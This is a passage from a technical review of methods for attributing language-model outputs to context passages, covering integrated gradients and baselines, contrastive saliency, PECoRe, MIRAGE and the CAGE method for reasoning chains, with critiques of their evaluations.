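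This uniqueness result has a narrow scope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that if averaging over several paths is allowed, a version of Shapley values also qualifies, and it can disagree with integrated gradients. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. If an answer needed a date from one document and a year from another, the axioms wouldn't determine how to divide the credit.

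Completeness gives the scores a unit, which averaged attention and AT2 lack. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as the property that gives meaning to a score's size and sign. The scores add up to the effect of replacing everything with the baseline, but one sentence's score need not equal the effect of removing that sentence alone.

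### Choosing a baseline for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image, which is a natural baseline for object-recognition models. For context attribution, it is sensible to replace only the context's embeddings with a baseline and leave the query and answer unchanged. The scores then add up to the answer's log-probability with the context minus its log-probability with the baseline in place of the context. The choice of baseline affects every score because each one contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so any token identical to its baseline scores zero. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves a classifier's special tokens unchanged in the baseline so that they receive no credit.

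Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a vector of zeros as the baseline. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero vector would represent a completely unimportant word. However, no word has that embedding, and a language model may behave unpredictably when given it.

Padding tokens, which software adds to bring texts to equal length, are another common baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a padding embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to a word with a specific meaning. It favors the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a missing word. Measurements in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) support this choice. A good baseline should produce an output near zero, and for sequences of 100 tokens the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. For a single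 token, both outputs were far from zero, at 1.36 with the mask token and 1.40 with padding.

Most models that generate text have no mask token. People often use the end-of-sequence token instead, since many such models also use it for padding. Its embedding is trained to mark the end of a document, so a context full of these tokens represents many document endings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the problem by using a model trained with masked tokens throughout. It argues that ordinary autoregressive models never learned to treat zero vectors and padding as missing information.

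### Points between words, steps and noise

Even with a good baseline, the points along the line match no real text. Halfway along, every context embedding is the average of a real word and the blank, so the gradients there describe the model's behaviour on input it has never encountered and never will. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) uses a bent path intended to stay closer to real words, but this gives up the straight line that the symmetry argument singled out.

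Gradients in deep networks are also noisy and can change sharply between neighbouring points. Averaging over many points smooths this out, but an average over a few can depend heavily on where they fall. Users of the method have several settings to choose. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested eight versions of integrated gradients, combining two baselines (a zero vector or a mask or padding token), two step counts (100 or 1,000) and two outputs (probabilities or logits).

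### Averaging over replacement words

One way around the baseline problem is to replace a token with every word that might have stood in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of the token at position $i$ of a prompt $P$ as

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid P)}{\sum_v p(v \mid P_{-i})\; p(y \mid P_{i \to v})}$$

where $v$ runs over the model's vocabulary, $P_{-i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ unknown, and $P_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ in that position. The denominator is the answer's average probability over all replacements, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so Bayes' rule supplies the weights: they combine the probability of $v$ after the preceding words with the probability of the following words given $v$.

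Suppose the month in the council notice could only be "May", with weight 0.4, or "April" or "June", with weight 0.3 each. If the footbridge answer has probability 0.80 with "May" and 0.10 with either alternative, the average is 0.38 and the score is ln(0.80/0.38) = 0.74. If the rest of the prompt made "May" almost certain, the score would be close to zero, so this method also misses the influence of redundant words.

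Scores can be negative, and in one case a negative score led researchers to fix a prompt. The prompt, given to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model gave a muddled answer, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly.

Shilpika and colleagues compared this score with input-times-gradient, gradient Shapley (which averages gradients at several points between a baseline and the input), and three methods based on perturbing the text. They used six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, seven short prompts and four measures of faithfulness. Their score was usually better than the others or close to them. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and the deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, much as the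 score itself does. The method also takes far more computation than any gradient, because scoring one token requires a run for every entry in the vocabulary, or about 128,000 runs for Llama-3.2. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most likely replacements.

### Adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that even integrated gradients can miss influence when the whole path lies in a flat region. Their example is $f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with both inputs at 0 and both baselines at −1. The output is 0 all along the path, so both scores are 0, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. This is only a limited objection, because integrated gradients explain the difference in output between the baseline and the input, and here there is none. The example does show how much the scores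 depend on the choice of baseline.

HETA multiplies one signal by a weighted sum of two others:

$$\text{Attr}(x_i) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a form of attention rollout that counts only paths ending at the target and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. $I_i$ measures how far the model's distribution over the next token shifts when token $i$ is masked. Both weights are 0.5 by default. The Hessian is too large to store because it has a row and a column for every entry of every embedding, so the method estimates the sums it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors.

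In one test, Pramanik and colleagues used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens' contributions to the target with values from another run and measured how much the target's log-probability fell. The rank correlation between attribution scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

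Curvature probably does not account for most of HETA's advantage. In the saturated example at $x = 2$, the second derivative is zero, like the gradient. Smooth functions behave similarly. For $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which Pramanik and colleagues use to show how gradients vanish, the slope at $z = -5$ is 0.0067 and the second derivative is 0.0066. The masking term ablates each token, so part of HETA's advantage comes from directly measuring an effect that gradients only estimate. When Pramanik and colleagues removed one component at a time, the share of cases in which the top five tokens included the true evidence fell from 0.86 to 0.77 without curvature, 0.73 without masking and 0.70 without the attention term.

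To test whether scores fall on the right evidence, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts that join a story passage to a science passage containing the answer. Their measure is the share of attribution on the science evidence, as marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5, minus the share on the story. By that definition it can't exceed 1, but the reported averages for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, which makes them hard to interpret. In an ordinary deletion test on GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, modestly above attention rollout at 0.53 and integrated gradients at 0.52. All three of HETA's components are non-negative, so it can't identify a passage that made the answer less likely.

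### Joining gradients and attention

Grad-ELLM, proposed by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses gradients to decide which parts of an attention layer's output matter. Its score for token $i$ in layer $k$ is

$$H_i^{(k)} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c w_c^{(k)}\, \lambda_i^{(k)}\, v_{i,c}^{(k)}\Big), \qquad w_c^{(k)} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_{t,c}^{(k)}}$$

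where $\ell_t$ is the logit of the token being generated, $o_t^{(k)}$ is the output of the attention layer at the position that predicts it, $v_i^{(k)}$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $c$ runs over the entries of these vectors. The weight $\lambda_i^{(k)}$ comes from attention. The final score adds up several layers.

Unlike norm-based weighting, this sum depends on a value vector's direction as well as its length, and it is large only if the vector points in a direction that raises the logit. The formula then sets negative results to zero, which again hides passages that counted against the answer. Like AT2, it misses a source whose content reached the answer through another passage.

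$\lambda_i^{(k)}$ uses the matching scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, instead of the softmax weights. This spreads credit over tokens that resemble the most attended one, but it can blur the ranking. In deletion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the softmax weights did better on average (0.284 against 0.269). Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using their own faithfulness measure, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods that were not tuned this way.

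### Where gradients beat attention

The same deletion tests show that the better signal depends on the task. Huang and Chan removed words in order of their scores, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. Higher numbers are better. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Score | IMDb film reviews | SST2 single sentences | BoolQ passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
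| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.267 |

Attention was clearly better than the gradient scores at finding the words that decided a review's sentiment, where two of the three pure gradient scores did worse than random. On BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage, attention barely beat random and the gradient scores did much better. Mistral-7B showed the same reversal, though integrated gradients beat attention only narrowly on BoolQ. Of the three tasks, BoolQ is the closest to answering from supplied documents. The attention scores came from the last layer alone, so the comparison doesn't cover averages over all layers or learned head coefficients.

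In Huang and Chan's test on BoolQ, integrated gradients did no better than plain gradients, which they were designed to improve on. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to save memory. Sundararajan and colleagues found that even simpler networks needed more, so the result may understate how well the method works.

Other comparisons are also mixed. In Kang and colleagues' image experiments, pixel gradients predicted the effects of ablation far better than averaged attention did. In Pramanik and colleagues' tests, attention rollout was better than plain gradients at ranking tokens by their measured effect, but integrated gradients more often placed true evidence among the top five tokens (52 per cent of cases against 41 per cent). Some of the noise may come from the target, since the gradient of a word's log-probability reflects anything that makes the word more likely, including grammar. Contrastive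 saliency is meant to filter out such influences by identifying what made the model write, for example, "May" instead of "April".

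## Contrastive saliency and the MIRAGE method

The question "Why did the model write 'May'?" has several answers. The words "reopened in" are followed naturally by a date, the user asked when something happened, and the council notice names this month. A plain gradient for "May" combines these influences in one score per token. The question "Why 'May' rather than 'April'?" isolates the evidence for one month over the other, because the grammar and the user's question favour both months about equally. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which applies contrastive questions to speech-to-text models, traces them to a 1990 paper by the philosopher Peter Lipton.

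*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the idea to language models. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary saliency often ranks the last word before the prediction highest. Here that word is "from", which explains why the next verb ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The scores highlighted "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it wrote "barking" rather than "walking".

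### The contrastive gradient

Contrastive saliency takes the gradient of a difference:

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}\big( q(y_t) - q(y_f) \big)$$

where $q$ is the model's logit for a token, $y_t$ is the token it wrote and $y_f$ is the alternative. As with a plain gradient, the score for a context token is either the norm of $g_i^*$ or its product with the embedding.

Suppose the model has written "The footbridge reopened in" and is about to write "May". These gradients are invented, and embeddings again have only two entries:

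| Word | Gradient for "May" | Gradient for "April" | Difference | L1 norm, "May" alone | L1 norm, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" (answer so far) | (0.9, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.1, 0.0) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "May" in s1 | (0.5, −0.2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| "April" in s2 | (0.1, −0.3) | (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The plain norm ranks "in" first by a wide margin. But "in" affects the two months almost identically, so its contrastive score is close to zero. The months in the context tie at 1.0 because a norm ignores direction. Multiplying by the embeddings from the earlier example, (2, 1) for "May" and (1, 2) for "April", gives 0.8 for the word that favoured the answer and −0.8 for the word that counted against it.

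The difference also removes one source of saturation. A log-probability is a logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The factor $1 - p$, which shrinks the plain gradient of the log-probability when the model is confident, therefore cancels out.

### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested the method on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In the pair "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", the word "teenagers" determines which is correct. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find such words automatically for five grammatical phenomena, then checked how highly each saliency method ranked them in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters.

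Contrastive scores matched the expected words better overall than plain scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This is encouraging for context attribution, where the evidence may be thousands of tokens before the answer, but BLiMP's sentences are only a few words long. The test assumes that the models used the word that determines the grammatically correct answer, so it measures plausibility.

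A second experiment asked whether the scores help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They gave 4,000 answers in total, with these results:

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 chose the wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
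| Input-times-gradient | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive input-times-gradient | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Ablation | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive ablation | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions did better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students' accuracy was close to chance even with the best explanations.

### Choosing the alternative

A contrastive score depends on the alternative, as the "barking" example shows. Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 alternatives each and grouped the alternatives that produced similar explanations. When the model had written "he", female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. Replacing one alternative with another of the same kind may therefore change the explanation little, but a different kind of word can point to different evidence.

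*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to explain why Qwen3 models fail on realistic benchmarks. Where an answer goes wrong, the procedure searches the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation. If it finds none, it searches the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that fails too, the researchers choose a token themselves. This works for studying individual errors, but a service that attributes every answer can't rely on someone to pick an alternative for every token.

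### PECoRe

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) chose the contrasting token automatically, using the token that the model would have written without the context. They used this in PECoRe, a method for finding where a translation depends on earlier sentences. For example, English "they" has no gender, but French requires a choice between "ils" and "elles", which may depend on an earlier sentence.

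PECoRe has two steps. Context-sensitive token identification finds the words in the translation that depend on the context, and contextual cues imputation finds the words in the context responsible for them. The first step is difficult because translations with and without context may differ in word order as well as in the word of interest. In one example, the model wrote "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. PECoRe therefore keeps the translation made with context and runs the model over it again without context. After "Sont-", the model without context would continue with "ils", which makes "ils" the alternative to "elles".

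Sarti and colleagues tested both steps on 650 English-to-French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the clues to them. For the first step, they compared several measures of how much the context changed a prediction. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, did as well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the token written. The share of the gradient that fell on the context performed poorly.

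Gradient scores were the most robust for the second step. The single attention head that best matched the human markings on each dataset lost the most accuracy when PECoRe's first step, rather than annotators, selected the context-dependent words. A head that tracks pronouns may be of little use for the other words that PECoRe selects.

Sarti and colleagues also applied PECoRe to unannotated translations of Wikipedia text, where it traced some errors to context that had influenced the translation without supporting it. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The model referred to the king and Madam Elizabeth with the feminine pronoun "elles", which PECoRe traced to the phrase about the women. In a sports report, the model turned a score of 26-00 into "26:00", which PECoRe traced to a kick-off time of 10:00.

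### MIRAGE step by step

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to answers based on retrieved documents. Its method, MIRAGE, turns PECoRe's scores into citations.

1. Generate an answer with the documents in the prompt.
2. Run the model over the same answer without the documents, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at each token:

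$$m_i = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}^i(v) \,\ln \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}^i(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}^i(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary.

3. Keep the answer tokens whose $m_i$ reaches a threshold.
4. For each of these tokens, take as the alternative $y_i^{\setminus c}$ the token the model would have written next without the documents, given the same answer so far.
5. Score every context token $c_j$ by the L2 norm of the contrastive gradient:

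$$a_j^i = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j} \big( p(y_i) - p(y_i^{\setminus c}) \big) \big\rVert_2$$

Both probabilities come from the run with the documents.

6. Keep only the highest-scoring context tokens, either the top three or the top 5 per cent.
7. For each sentence of the answer, cite every document that contains one of these tokens.

The threshold in step 3 can come from annotated examples, in which case Qi and colleagues call it calibrated. Otherwise it is the mean of the answer's own scores plus one standard deviation.

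Suppose the user had already named the year and the model answered, "It reopened in May." With the documents, the model gives "May" a probability of 0.90, "April" 0.05 and each of the other ten months 0.005. Without them, it can only guess, and gives "April" 0.12 and every other month 0.08. The KL divergence at this position is

$$0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.08} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.12} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.005}{0.08} = 2.18 - 0.04 - 0.14 = 2.0$$

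If the scores for the five tokens, including the full stop, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.75. The threshold is 1.25, so only "May" exceeds it. The alternative is "April", the model's best guess without the documents. Step 5 is a search for the context tokens that affect the choice between the two months.

Because the uncalibrated threshold is relative, it can produce both false positives and false negatives. If all five scores were a hundred times smaller, "May" would still pass, even though the documents had hardly affected the answer. If the scores were 0.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0, the threshold would be 2.38 and no token would pass, even though almost the whole answer depended on the documents. Once a token passes, step 6 always produces a citation, because some context token always has the highest score.

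Another problem is that the gradient norm can lead MIRAGE to cite a passage that made the answer less likely. If the probabilities in the footbridge example responded like the logits in the earlier table, "May" in the council notice and "April" in the contractor's newsletter would get the same score, and MIRAGE could cite the newsletter.

The formula in step 5 also fails when the written token was already the model's first choice without the documents. The written token and the alternative are then the same, so their difference is zero and so is every gradient. This can happen even when the KL divergence is high, for example when the documents raise the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.95. PECoRe's version avoids the zero difference by taking the second probability from the run without context. But that probability doesn't depend on the context embeddings, so its gradient is zero and the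 score reduces to a plain gradient. PECoRe's other option, the gradient of the KL divergence itself, has neither problem.

### Agreement with human annotators

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had judged whether each retrieved document supported an answer written by a small multilingual model. MIRAGE requires the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, so Qi and colleagues reran that model and kept the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which it reproduced the original answer.

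They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether one text follows from another. TRUE works mainly in English, so they tested it on both the original texts and machine translations. The table gives average agreement with the annotators over the five languages:

| Method | Top 3 tokens | Top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, calibrated on 142 examples | 84.8% | 86.7% |
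| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 79.0% | 83.4% |

TRUE agreed with the annotators in 84.2 per cent of cases with translation and 68.0 per cent without it. In Bengali, it agreed in only 33.8 per cent of cases without translation. MIRAGE varied much less between languages because it relied on a model that already worked in all of them.

Some entailment models agree with XOR-AttriQA's annotators more often than MIRAGE does. On the full dataset, Qi and colleagues forced the model to reproduce the annotated answers and used only MIRAGE's first step, with one document at a time. Agreement was 86.9 per cent with calibration and 82.7 per cent without. In earlier work, an entailment model trained on a million examples had reached 92.2 per cent, and Google's PaLM 2 had reached 94.1 per cent after training on 250 examples. Those models judged only whether a document supported an answer. The annotators had judged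 the same thing, so XOR-AttriQA measures plausibility.

### Citations in longer answers

The other test used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Zephyr and LLaMA 2 Chat, both with 7 billion parameters, were given five retrieved documents and prompted to answer with citations, which Qi and colleagues call self-citation. The researchers then removed those citations and used MIRAGE, without calibration, to add new ones to the same text.

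TRUE served as the judge. Recall measures whether the cited documents together entail a sentence, and precision measures whether each citation is necessary. These are averages over three sets of answers:

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5 per cent | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
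| LLaMA 2 | self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5 per cent | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's F1 score was much higher for Zephyr but barely higher for LLaMA 2, where recall rose but precision fell sharply. The gains in recall are also partly due to a weak baseline. Zephyr left 54.5 per cent of its sentences uncited and LLaMA 2 left 62.4 per cent, and uncited sentences score zero for both precision and recall. Part of MIRAGE's advantage may therefore come simply from leaving fewer sentences uncited.

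MIRAGE's results also depended on the prompt. When the prompt no longer asked for citations, the best F1 scores fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for LLaMA 2, although the answers became slightly more correct. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models drew less on the documents without that request.

### The alarm code and the entailment judge

Qi and colleagues use several examples to argue that MIRAGE reflects what the model did. One question was how a library bar code sets off the security alarm. According to the third document, entering a code on the keypad should stop the siren when a home alarm goes off by accident. Zephyr wrote that entering the code could prevent false alarms. The document didn't say that, but Zephyr's own citation and TRUE both credited it, probably because the wording was so similar, while MIRAGE cited nothing. In another answer to the same question, Zephyr wrote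 that someone could cancel the alarm with a password at the keypad, and MIRAGE did cite the third document.

Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, which it is if the aim is to find support, but it looks more like a failure to measure influence. A question about library books gives a model little reason to mention keypads, so the sentence about preventing false alarms probably came from misreading the third document. An influence score should identify the passage that the model misread. Removing the document and measuring the sentence's probability would have shown whether the document influenced the sentence, but Qi and colleagues don't report doing so.

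In another example, which has the opposite problem, two retrieved documents were parts of the same web article about overbooked flights, and both titles included the website's name, Science ABC. When Zephyr wrote "According to a report from Science ABC", MIRAGE cited both documents. Only one contained the facts in the sentence, so TRUE would count the other as a wrong citation. But that document's title may well have made Zephyr more likely to write the name. If so, the scoring penalised MIRAGE for correctly reporting an influence.

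An entailment model can't distinguish these cases, because its only inputs are the document and the sentence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the effect of this limitation by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original date must have used knowledge stored in its weights, and one that gave the false date must have used the passages. For all six language models in the study, an entailment model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing at separating the two groups of answers. F1 scores based on TRUE's judgements are therefore weak evidence that MIRAGE found the documents Zephyr and LLaMA 2 had used.

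Qi and colleagues acknowledge that TRUE is unreliable in difficult cases, that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and that the datasets were fairly similar. They also note that the choice of gradient in step 5 can strongly affect faithfulness. MIRAGE would work with other scores in place of the gradient, including attention rollout.

### Tests since 2024

Later researchers have used MIRAGE mostly as a baseline. In 2025, *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* ran the official implementation on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored how well the documents justified the citations. MIRAGE did worse than simply prompting the model to cite, scoring 52.9 against 60.9 on ASQA and 39.5 against 43.8 on ELI5. It did slightly better on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of names, with 23.7 against 21.5. MIRAGE's earlier advantage on ELI5 didn't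 carry over to this newer model, which was probably better at following instructions to cite.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, tested whether methods could identify the sentence marked as evidence in three question-answering datasets, using Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. Their method removes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's predictions change across the whole answer. It beat every baseline, including MIRAGE and ContextCite, by about 10.7 per cent on average. Removing each sentence may well be more accurate than estimating its effect from a gradient, but this test also rewards finding sentences that support the answer.

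Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring faithfulness in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. Using 200 questions with five passages each, they altered the context documents according to each method's scores and measured the effect on the output. LIME and methods based on Shapley values did far better than both MIRAGE and ContextCite. Randl and colleagues attribute the gap to MIRAGE and ContextCite scoring the answer as a whole instead of each token separately. But Qi and colleagues designed MIRAGE to produce separate scores for each answer token it selects, so the comparison may understate its accuracy.

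*On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used MIRAGE to measure how much each passage in a prompt influenced the answers of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. Each prompt contained one relevant passage and three distractors. On one set of factual questions, an average of 0.9 distractors per question received a higher total score than the relevant passage. It is unclear from the scores alone whether irrelevant passages often influenced the model more than the relevant one or MIRAGE's scores were noisy.

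Researchers can check such scores more directly if they know in advance which information the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) constructs four scenarios where this is known and uses them to evaluate ablation and three other methods that highlight the influential parts of a context. The framework works with any such method, so it could also test MIRAGE.

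Abbas and colleagues provide evidence about the signal MIRAGE uses in its first step. Using their substituted facts as ground truth, they compared ten ways of telling whether an answer came from the passages or from knowledge stored in the model's weights. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context at the disputed token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Similar comparisons over a whole sentence scored 0.67 and 0.70, which supports MIRAGE's decision to examine tokens individually.

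But most of this signal came from the model's predictions before it saw the passages, so it mainly showed whether the model already knew the fact. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal isn't accurate enough to act on. MIRAGE's first step has the same weakness. If the model already knew that the footbridge reopened in May, the KL divergence at "May" would be small, and MIRAGE would probably cite nothing for it even if the model had copied the month from the council notice.

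## Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A context passage may shape a reasoning step, and the model may then take the facts in its answer from that step alone. A score for the passage's direct influence on the answer does not capture this mediated influence.

Suppose a user asks when the bridge to Harle Mill reopened. A visitor guide says that the way to the mill is over the Aldmoor footbridge, and the council notice gives the date. The model writes a reasoning step, "The bridge to Harle Mill is the Aldmoor footbridge, which reopened on 4 May 2019," and then answers, "May 2019." These are invented shares of direct influence:

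| | Council notice | Visitor guide | Question | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the reasoning step | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| On the answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The notice has a total influence of 0.77 on the answer, but only 0.05 of that is direct. The rest passes through the step. The notice supplied 0.80 of the step and the step supplied 0.90 of the answer, so this path carries 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Counting only direct influence would give the notice little weight and the guide none.

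Ablation also misses this influence if the reasoning stays in place. Suppose the step has probability 0.50 with the notice and 0.01 without it, and the answer, given the step, has probability 0.95 with the notice and 0.90 without it. Removing the notice lowers the log-probability of the answer given the step by only 0.05, because the step still states the date. It lowers the joint log-probability of the step and the answer by 3.97.

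Gradients also stop at the reasoning text, because each token the model chooses re-enters the network as a new embedding. A backward pass ends at that embedding and can't continue to the passage that led the model to choose the token. AT2's tests on a reasoning model treated the reasoning as one more source, which credits a reasoning step without tracing it back to the context passages that influenced it.

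*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one example from RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text. As its reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80 per cent to over 90. Of the input tokens the model needed, 26 per cent were among the top-scoring tenth when it answered directly, but fewer than 10 per cent were when it reasoned first.

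### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which extends the calculation above to reasoning of any length. CAGE can use any method that scores the effect of earlier text on a generated token or sentence.

1. Score each generated sentence against everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences.
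2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so that they add up to one.
3. Put the results in a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$.
4. Add up the influence along all paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

5. Take the rows of $Y$ for the target sentences and keep the columns for the prompt.

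$A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ holds those that pass through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ holds those that pass through two, and so on. The series ends because earlier text can influence later text but not the reverse. In the example, CAGE assigns 0.77 to the notice, 0.135 to the guide and 0.095 to the question, which again add up to one.

Multiplying shares assumes that the part of a step used in the answer came from the step's sources in the same proportions as the whole step. If only the date was used, the notice's share should be higher than 0.77. Scoring tokens instead of sentences would reduce this error, but Walker and Ewetz scored sentences to save computation.

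Step 2 also hides any passage that counted against the answer. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the division, the products along the paths changed sign and cancelled out, and some totals grew so large that they made the rest negligible.

### RISE and MAS

Tests of these methods mostly use two deletion scores. Both mask parts of the prompt in order of attribution, highest first, without restoring what has gone, and measure the probability of the original response after each step. RISE, named after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers, is the area under the resulting curve. MAS (magnitude aligned scoring) adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the measured effects. In simplified form:

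$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k, \qquad \text{MAS} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( f_k + |f_k - s_k| \big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $f_k$ is the response's score after step $k$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_k$ is the share of the total attribution that belongs to text still in place. Lower is better for both.

In the original footbridge question, $f$ might fall to 0.10 without s1, 0.05 without s1 and s3, and 0 without all three sentences. A method that scores s1, s3 and s2 at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 would then have a RISE of 0.05 and a MAS of 0.06. Scores of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 would give the same removal order and therefore the same RISE, but a MAS of 0.32, because they make the three sentences look almost equally important.

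Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct scores. They used five base methods, including integrated gradients and masking single sentences. The tasks were MoreHopQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and a task in which the model repeats some of the facts in its prompt. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on RISE and MAS, by 11 per cent on average and 30 per cent at most. It also did better in all 40 comparisons with smaller models on these tasks and in all 40 on maths problems, where the average improvement was 16 per cent.

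CAGE's wins varied in size, and some were tiny. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the RISE of sentence masking on MoreHopQA from 0.305 to 0.230, but it lowered another base method's RISE on the facts task only from 0.185 to 0.184. The comparisons also share models and examples, so the 40 wins are much weaker evidence than 40 independent wins would be.

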